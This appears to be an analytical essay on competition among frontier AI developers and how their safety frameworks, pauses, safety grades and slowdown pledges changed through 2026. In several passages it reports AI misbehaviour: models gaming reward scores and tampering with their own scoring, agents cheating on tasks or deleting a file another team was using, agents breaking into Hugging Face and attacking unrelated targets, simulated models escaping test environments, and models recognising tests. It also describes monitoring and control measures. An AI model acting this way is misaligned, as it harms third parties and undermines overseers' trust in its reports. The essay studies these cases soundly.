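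They also give the main arguments against it. A company that has promised to pause faces public scrutiny if it goes ahead anyway, and a pause would be a convincing signal of danger. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable but justifies deployment would not have the same effect. Other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without publishing more about their risks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

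The collective action argument doesn't explain why Anthropic made so few unconditional promises in exchange. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required board approval for releasing very capable models. Either would have been much less burdensome than a pause. Anthropic instead sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

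The timing supports the view that Anthropic changed the rules because they were about to become burdensome. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company stated on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold. However, Anthropic had already decided not to rely on its uncertain assessment, and on 10 February it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

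### Later changes to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In an April revision, it said it could still pause when the policy did not require it to, and it described the changes as mostly a clarification. Zhu separately traced that revision and found that it weakened four commitments, added one and left 56 unchanged. Later in April, Anthropic strengthened outside oversight by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

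The July revision tightened one reporting rule and loosened another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to disclosing every redaction in its public Risk Reports. But it guarantees complete versions only to a group of at least 200 employees, whereas all staff with regular clearance were previously to receive them. Anthropic attributed the narrower access to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

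### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced the trial version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and pointed to the new version when a journalist asked about reports that it had cut its testing time. But Zhu found that OpenAI had weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments it materially changed. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The new version has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item changelog doesn't mention this change.

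Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision was less one-sided: it weakened 17 commitments, strengthened 7 and added 8. It dropped the "2x" from its definition of accelerated research and replaced three named review councils with an "appropriate governance function". The company's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened more commitments than it weakened. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within six weeks of one another on public tests in February 2026, so a close race did not always lead to weaker rules.

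All three companies' frameworks now refer to rivals. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind may consider how much risk its models add relative to competitors' models. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If it has a significant lead, it would wait until it can make a strong safety case, much as the founding model predicts. If all rivals with similar models can already make such a case, it would wait until it matches their precautions.

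### More frameworks and stronger safeguards

In early 2023, when OpenAI's lead was large, no developer had a safety framework. According to documents Zhu collected, five had one by the end of 2024, and another seven followed in February 2025. Written rules spread as the gap closed, the opposite of what a simple race-to-the-bottom model would predict. Anthropic claims some credit for this because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its own. But none of the leading Chinese developers is among the twelve.

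Some of the rules also had practical effects. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. This was a precaution, as Anthropic had not established that its models had crossed the threshold requiring them. Anthropic says that it built better filters because of the policy and that some other companies now use similar ones.

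The same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. It had already excluded employees working for highly sophisticated states from the threats it had to guard against, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. It argued that protection against them was unnecessary at this level because the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not employees stealing the model. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it is awkward that Anthropic narrowed the standard just before meeting it.

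Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. Together with the February 2026 revision, this suggests that a company keeps precautions that don't put it behind its rivals and makes more burdensome ones depend on what those rivals do. Risk Reports fit this pattern because they take staff time and expose the company to criticism, but Anthropic can publish one without delaying a model.

### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

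On 10 November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research (*Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with earlier versions. In October, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

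Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of AI, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall, so a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

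Anthropic relied on the second route. It cited its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. Acting on a forecast is also sensible, because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so readers cannot check the forecast.

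Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to pause. Under the policy, it must do ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It must also test its models' alignment systematically, improve its own search for jailbreaks, and publish its progress, subject to outside review. Security strong enough to resist top-tier states remains only a recommendation to the industry.

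The February rewrite therefore made a difference within nine months. The old policy had set its higher threshold for AI research at a similar doubling of progress. It would have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards, pause, or openly invoke the exception for rivals. The new policy promises a delay in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which would have been hard to claim when OpenAI was roughly level with it on public tests. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

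The episode also partly supports the case for the new policy. Williams and Freund had warned that expensive consequences discourage a company from admitting that it has reached a threshold. Anthropic admitted reaching one once those consequences were gone, although the legal duty to inform investors may have mattered more.

By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company said it was still assessing the data and the implications, and that further reports would follow.

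### Closer rivals, learning or law?

Lessons from experience explain some revisions well. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its main rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic also admitted that it had missed the old deadline by three days and left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. A company with no competitors might have made the same change after a year's experience.

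The law had a smaller effect, and a legal minimum can give a company a reason to do less than it had promised voluntarily. Microsoft, for example, reduced reviews of its framework from every six months to every twelve, saying this brought them into line with regulatory obligations. Weakenings made up 78% of the revisions Zhu traced before California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026 and 72% of those afterwards, too small a change to credit to the law.

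The effect of the gap's size is harder to assess because every revision came after OpenAI had lost its long lead in early 2024, so there are none from a period with a wide gap for comparison. While the race was close, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly weakened their commitments, while Google DeepMind did so in 2025 and partly reversed direction in 2026.

Anthropic withdrew a commitment to future precautions and gave its fear of less careful rivals as the reason, which is the best evidence that competition mattered. But it kept the safeguards already in use.

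## Is it the leader or the follower that cuts safety?

Anthropic said it withdrew its promise to pause because its rivals were less careful. In the founding model, too, the follower is less careful than the leader, and Stafford and colleagues expect the greatest danger from a follower that is both capable and hostile. Researchers have tested how people and language models behave in a simple race, and outside organisations have compared the developers themselves.

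### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 340 people play a version of the race modelled by Han and colleagues. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one other participant. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

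Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The prize for finishing ahead was much larger, at 100 points, and tied players split it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

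The 90% and 60% groups both chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, although the researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful. The researchers later added a 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Participants' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

The size of the prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe. Nine rounds is the average length under the rules.

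| Maximum risk | Never Unsafe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

One Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize instead of half. Even in the 90% group, it carried only a 10% risk of a setback, so the temptation to choose Unsafe once was almost equally strong in all three groups.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the fullest version of the main analysis, a participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a round in which both players were Safe would have a 65% chance if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Participants also tended to go back to Safe after a rival did, so they followed each other in both directions, unlike the lopsided pattern that political scientists look for in a race to the bottom.

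Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind makes people hasty is weak. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step behind raises the same participant's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 57%. This estimate is statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for each player's first choice (p = 0.048 with it, 0.113 without). After a round in which the participant chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again than those who were behind.

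Some of the effect could be hidden, because Unsafe choices put a player ahead, so hasty people tend to lead. But the researchers looked for both effects only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely. The effect of the rival's move is more robust, but it also shrinks, from 65% to 57%, and narrowly misses significance in a model that allows some pairs to be consistently hastier than others.

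### How language models play the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the game under the same rules as the human participants. People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

People also varied more than any one model did. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. Opus 5 was also far more sensitive to risk than people were, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

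The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84% to 87% of the time, whatever its position. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, GPT-5-nano instead chose Unsafe more often when it was leading than when it was last. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because players who chose Unsafe more often had taken the lead by doing so.

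These rates are poor evidence about the companies that made the models. OpenAI's two small models differed by 37 percentage points, and describing the executive as a bold risk-taker instead of a very cautious one raised a model's rate by 50 to 98 points. The models also may not have understood the game. In a detailed check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

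### What can a £5 game show about companies?

Participants received £2 plus a bonus of at most £5, and 44% of them were from South Africa. None had to answer to a board, employees or a regulator. The 56% figure therefore doesn't show how often a company would cut precautions. The experiment is better evidence that people become more likely to cut corners when they see a rival do it, even when the danger to themselves is unchanged.

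That mechanism may be weaker among developers. The players saw each other's choices after every round, but developers seldom know how thoroughly a rival has tested a model. They can more easily see what the rival has released and what its published rules require.

The game also imposed no setback on players who finished behind, so someone with no hope of winning could choose Unsafe without any risk. A real developer in last place can still cause an accident, lose customers or face a lawsuit. Being behind had only a weak effect even under these conditions, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that followers are hasty simply because they are behind. But the game also left out the founding model's risk of a disaster that harms everyone.

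### How do the real developers compare?

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and also funded Han's research on the race experiment. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area.

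The table shows each company's grades next to its distance from the leader in Epoch's data for mid-August 2026. The last column covers only risk assessment, meaning the tests a company ran or allowed on its current models.

| Developer | Behind the leader | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leader | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Under 1 month | C+ | C | C+ |
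| Google DeepMind | Under 6 months | C | C | C+ |
| Alibaba | Under 6 months | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | Under 6 months | D | F | D− |
| Meta | Just over 6 months | D | D+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek | Just over 6 months | D | F | F |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Over 6 months | D | D− | F |
| Mistral | Over 6 months | – | F | F |

The three companies that have taken turns leading since 2023 also have the three best safety grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a "clear divide" between them and the rest. This fits the founding model's prediction that followers take fewer precautions. But among the followers, those closer to the leader did not consistently get better or worse grades. Alibaba and xAI were closer to the leader than Meta and scored lower, while Moonshot, third on public tests in August, is not in the index.

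Anthropic is also hard to explain with any theory based on a company's position in the race. According to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting *IEEE Spectrum*, it received a C in the 2024 edition, while the other five companies got a D+ or lower. It kept the top place in later editions, although it was a follower for most of those roughly two years, with OpenAI ahead on public tests.

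The grades show that followers took fewer precautions, but the best-documented cuts came mostly from companies at or near the front. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Mistral had no published safety framework to weaken. The four companies that weakened their pledges had also once banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually moved toward the position of xAI and Mistral, which sought defence work.

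### How far can the grades be trusted?

The index depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu were the only five of the nine companies to answer the institute's questionnaire, and they also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a score directly, because it is one of the indicators and gives the reviewers more evidence. xAI answered for every earlier edition but not this one, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may reflect the missing answers rather than a change in how it tests models.

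Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Small differences in score, such as Zhipu's 0.88 against Alibaba's 0.87 on a scale where an A is 4, mean little.

The institute is also not a neutral observer. According to a summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the index is meant to create reputational pressure to offset the rewards for putting profit first. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could test its models thoroughly and still reject that policy. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

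The risk assessment grades are more useful than the overall grades for comparing developers by position because they leave out public statements and company structure. The top three developers have the same grade for risk assessment and still score above the others, so differences in messaging alone cannot explain the gap. A less worrying explanation is that a model several months behind the frontier may need fewer new tests because rivals have already released something similar, but that would not justify an F, especially for a company that publishes a model's weights and cannot recall it.

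### Do cheating rates show the same divide?

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched a public record of its results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. One of its tests covers 20 models and 25 scenarios and measures how often a model cheats when it works as an agent on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using.

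OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. The Taiwanese report *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026) gives a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and rates of 10% or more for models from xAI, Zhipu, Moonshot and the chipmaker Nvidia.

Google's results show why a cheating rate is a poor measure of a company's safety effort, even though the rates seem to show the same divide as the index. Its flagship Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a difference of almost 55 percentage points between two models covered by the same safety framework. Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, which come from different companies, differ by only about 7 points. A developer can therefore look careful or careless depending on which of its models the tester picks.

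Customers who pay for an agent to fix a program want the program to work, so a company that cared only about sales would also try to reduce cheating. A low cheating rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test, as GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, often did in Apollo's experiments.

Safeguards against weapons are closer to the precautions in the race models, because they mainly protect people other than the customer. Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. Both models' developers are near the front, so this difference has little to do with who leads and who follows.

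### What else could explain the differences?

**Leaders' beliefs.** The reviewers criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI, and Mistral came last. Lasting differences in belief would also explain why Anthropic has kept the top rank whether it was ahead or behind. But the index partly builds in this link, because one indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. xAI is a counterexample. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about dangerous AI for years, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no procedure tying xAI's danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

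Large companies can afford more safety work, but evidently they do not always do it. Google, Meta and Alibaba are all very large, and their overall grades run from C to D−. Anthropic was much smaller than any of them when it first ranked highest.

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor how people use the model or stop them from removing its safeguards. The index gives credit for preventing such changes, which puts open developers at a disadvantage. This may partly explain the low grades of the Chinese companies and Mistral. It does not explain xAI's F or the cheating rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash, because xAI's newest models and Gemini 3.8 Flash are closed.

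National law doesn't explain the failing grades well, since the three companies that failed come from the United States, China and Europe. Anthropic and xAI are subject to the same American laws, yet their grades are further apart than those of any two Chinese companies. Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules. Law better explains what the three Chinese companies have in common. None had published a safety framework, and the reviewers thought their ratings owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own initiative. One reviewer called leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

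The Chinese companies also differed from one another. The Future of Life Institute credits Zhipu with building some safety research into its products and taking measures against threats from models it uses internally. Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek received no comparable praise.

Chinese researchers outside these companies also work on frontier risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, examines whether agents become more dangerous as they expand their own memory and tools, and whether models could escape and copy themselves. It also proposes countermeasures, including a better way to repair security flaws. Such work makes it less plausible that Chinese developers lack access to the necessary expertise, but it does not show how much testing DeepSeek or Alibaba does before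 a release.

### Did developers that changed position change their conduct?

Following one company over time removes many of these other explanations, because its founders and home country usually stay the same. OpenAI is the best case of a leader whose rivals caught up. It later weakened its safety framework and gave some outside evaluators only days to test its models, as the founding race model would predict. But its overall index grade rose from D+ or lower in 2024 to C+ in December 2025, before slipping to C. The index has added companies and indicators, so the rise may partly reflect a change in measurement, but the grades do not suggest a general collapse in precautions.

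DeepSeek, by contrast, fell from second place on public tests in January 2025 to more than six months behind the leader by August 2026. Under the founding model, it should have become more cautious as the gap widened, but its grade fell from D to F between December 2025 and July 2026. This is only weak evidence against the model, because DeepSeek did not answer the questionnaire and the grades reflect little of what it does in private.

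Anthropic took first place on public tests in June 2026, too late for the index to show whether its conduct changed. That September, it gave METR more time for testing but gave the UK institute no early access. In any case, its lead was so small that the founding model would predict little extra caution.

Meta and xAI were both followers throughout, but their grades moved in opposite directions. Meta rose from a failing grade in 2024 to a D+ by July 2026. It also published a more detailed framework and began paying outsiders for finding flaws that could lead to catastrophe, although the reviewers criticised it for suppressing dissent among staff. xAI fell from a D to an F over the last two editions. Being behind therefore cannot by itself explain why one company's grade rose and the other's fell.

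## When did developers hold back, and did they slow down?

In the original race-to-the-bottom model, a leading developer takes no precautions once a rival catches up. By 2026 the leading developers were within weeks of one another on public tests, yet Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model or stopped some training that year. The table lists the main cases, which the companies describe in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Most involve reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software scores the results.

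| Developer | What it held back | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview's training, which it wound back to an earlier point | 3 days of work, in February | The model was learning to game its scores |
| Anthropic | General release of a Mythos-class model | 9 weeks from 7 April | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks | About a month from April | Faulty tasks, some of which rewarded cheating |
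| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks in the summer | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | To gather more evidence that its models behave as intended |
| Anthropic | Training on higher-risk tasks | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | To add real-time monitoring |

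### Why did Anthropic withhold Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to 11 outside partners, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that attackers could do great damage with the same ability. According to Anthropic's system card, the company's scaling policy did not require the restriction.

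The main cost was the lost revenue from nine weeks of general sales, which outsiders can't estimate. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. At full price, the free use equals about 1% of what the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Anthropic was short of chips at the time, so the restriction may also have spared it from serving a model that needs a lot of computing power to everyone, making the sacrifice smaller than it appeared.

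Anthropic still used the model internally despite the restriction. Its staff had worked with an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour check for signs of misalignment. This was the first time the company had required such a check before wide internal use. The public got its first Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the early version.

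OpenAI was level with Anthropic or close behind. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos similarly capable of cyberattacks, although the simulated company network they broke into had no active defences. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, pointed out on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. Within about three weeks, the restriction on Mythos no longer kept this level of skill off the market. OpenAI did limit a more permissive version to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

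Some critics thought the restriction was a sales tactic. Marcus notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the announcement, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and put the model on sale. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to people who dismiss such warnings as marketing.

Anthropic did gain publicity, as critics say, but Mythos Preview was also a real advance. In February, the UK institute AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. The June release was also consistent with the plan Anthropic described in April, which was to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous model and eventually offer Mythos-class models widely. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general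 use* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards block hacking and sensitive biology questions. It remains unclear whether Anthropic ended the restriction because those safeguards were ready or because GPT-5.5 had made waiting less useful.

### What did the August pauses cost?

OpenAI paused a large training run. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week stop in reinforcement learning and said its largest planned run was still waiting. It gave no start date for that run, and smaller-scale training continued. It cited both Astra's results and the July incident in which its models had broken into Hugging Face.

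OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point. OpenAI was 0.8 points behind Anthropic in mid-August, so a pause of that length was not trivial. But Astra came out in September and led the index by 2 points, so the pause did not stop OpenAI from taking the lead.

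The lasting slowdown may be larger. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. With the same number of chips, work that once took ten days would take about twelve, so this is the kind of precaution the race models describe.

OpenAI stopped without any public sign that its main rival would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said on 14 August that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended training on higher-risk tasks for several weeks. The two pauses almost certainly overlapped, so for part of August both companies were holding back while publicly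 seeming to disagree about whether they needed to.

Other motives could explain restraint in a close race. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause. Both companies also had to protect their own systems, which a model that can break out of a test can damage. These reasons apply whatever rivals do, and they help to explain why Anthropic paused some training six months after Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had defended dropping the promise to pause. Firstpost reported that Kaplan saw little sense in one-sided commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead", but a company that rejects a binding promise can still stop for a few weeks when it sees a reason to.

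Anthropic's earlier pause, in April, is better evidence of whether it slowed down. The company wrote that it had been producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged over 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported this reassignment along with the response to the July incidents, but most of the work came earlier, and by early summer most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual jobs.

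Anthropic later tested what happens when faulty tasks get into training, using 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that rushing this part of development can make a model more dangerous. Customers don't want a model that cheats either, so the April freeze was partly a commercial decision.

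Outsiders did not learn about the freeze until the end of August, so it could not have encouraged a rival to pause too.

### From the July statement to the White House accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

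The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. None of the first twenty people listed is from xAI or a Chinese developer. Common knowledge would matter in a coordination game, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helped to create common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

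On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a group of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

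Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He argued that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR the kind of continuing access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
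2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

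Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei said pacing would not mean halting training, and he did not promise that Anthropic would train or release models more slowly on its own. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated eleven days before the essay, Anthropic wrote that they had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that two rivals endorsed the essay the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development should be paced and said his company would also let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz adds that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

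On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's term for AI. The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord sets out four layers of control.

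1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

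The accord creates no new legal requirements and, unlike Amodei's steps, sets no limit on the rate of progress. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Its third layer resembles Amodei's first step but doesn't specify how much access the auditor gets. The auditors report to the company's own board, so a rival would learn little from their work unless the company published it. The accord therefore doesn't let rivals check each other, which voluntary restraint depends on in the models.

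The participants disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. That same day, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more independent and persistent in everyday life.

### Were the calls self-serving?

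According to Berkowitz, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The criticism has some merit. After the essay came out, Anthropic's head of public policy called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China, and for a law letting the government block unsafe models. The ban would hold back the Chinese developers that had been catching up with the leaders. The law would apply to Anthropic too, but a large company can more easily afford to comply than a small one.

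Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, which gave them another reason to look responsible, though a promise to grow more slowly might also have put investors off. According to Basu, Altman said at the end of September that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it had another way to raise money during the delay.

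A company could call for a slowdown out of self-interest or sincerity, and it is hard to tell which. Actions that could hurt the company are better evidence of sincerity. Giving evaluators the same access as an employee is a moderate risk, since they may find something embarrassing, and METR's staff had already been working at Anthropic since August. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, which limits how far outsiders can rely on such access.

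### Did anyone slow down after September?

Release dates show no slowdown, though the number of releases is a poor measure of how large each advance was. By 6 October Anthropic was offering security professionals Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. By early December testers had results for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's strongest public models arrived about 12 weeks apart between June and September, and about 10 weeks apart between September and November.

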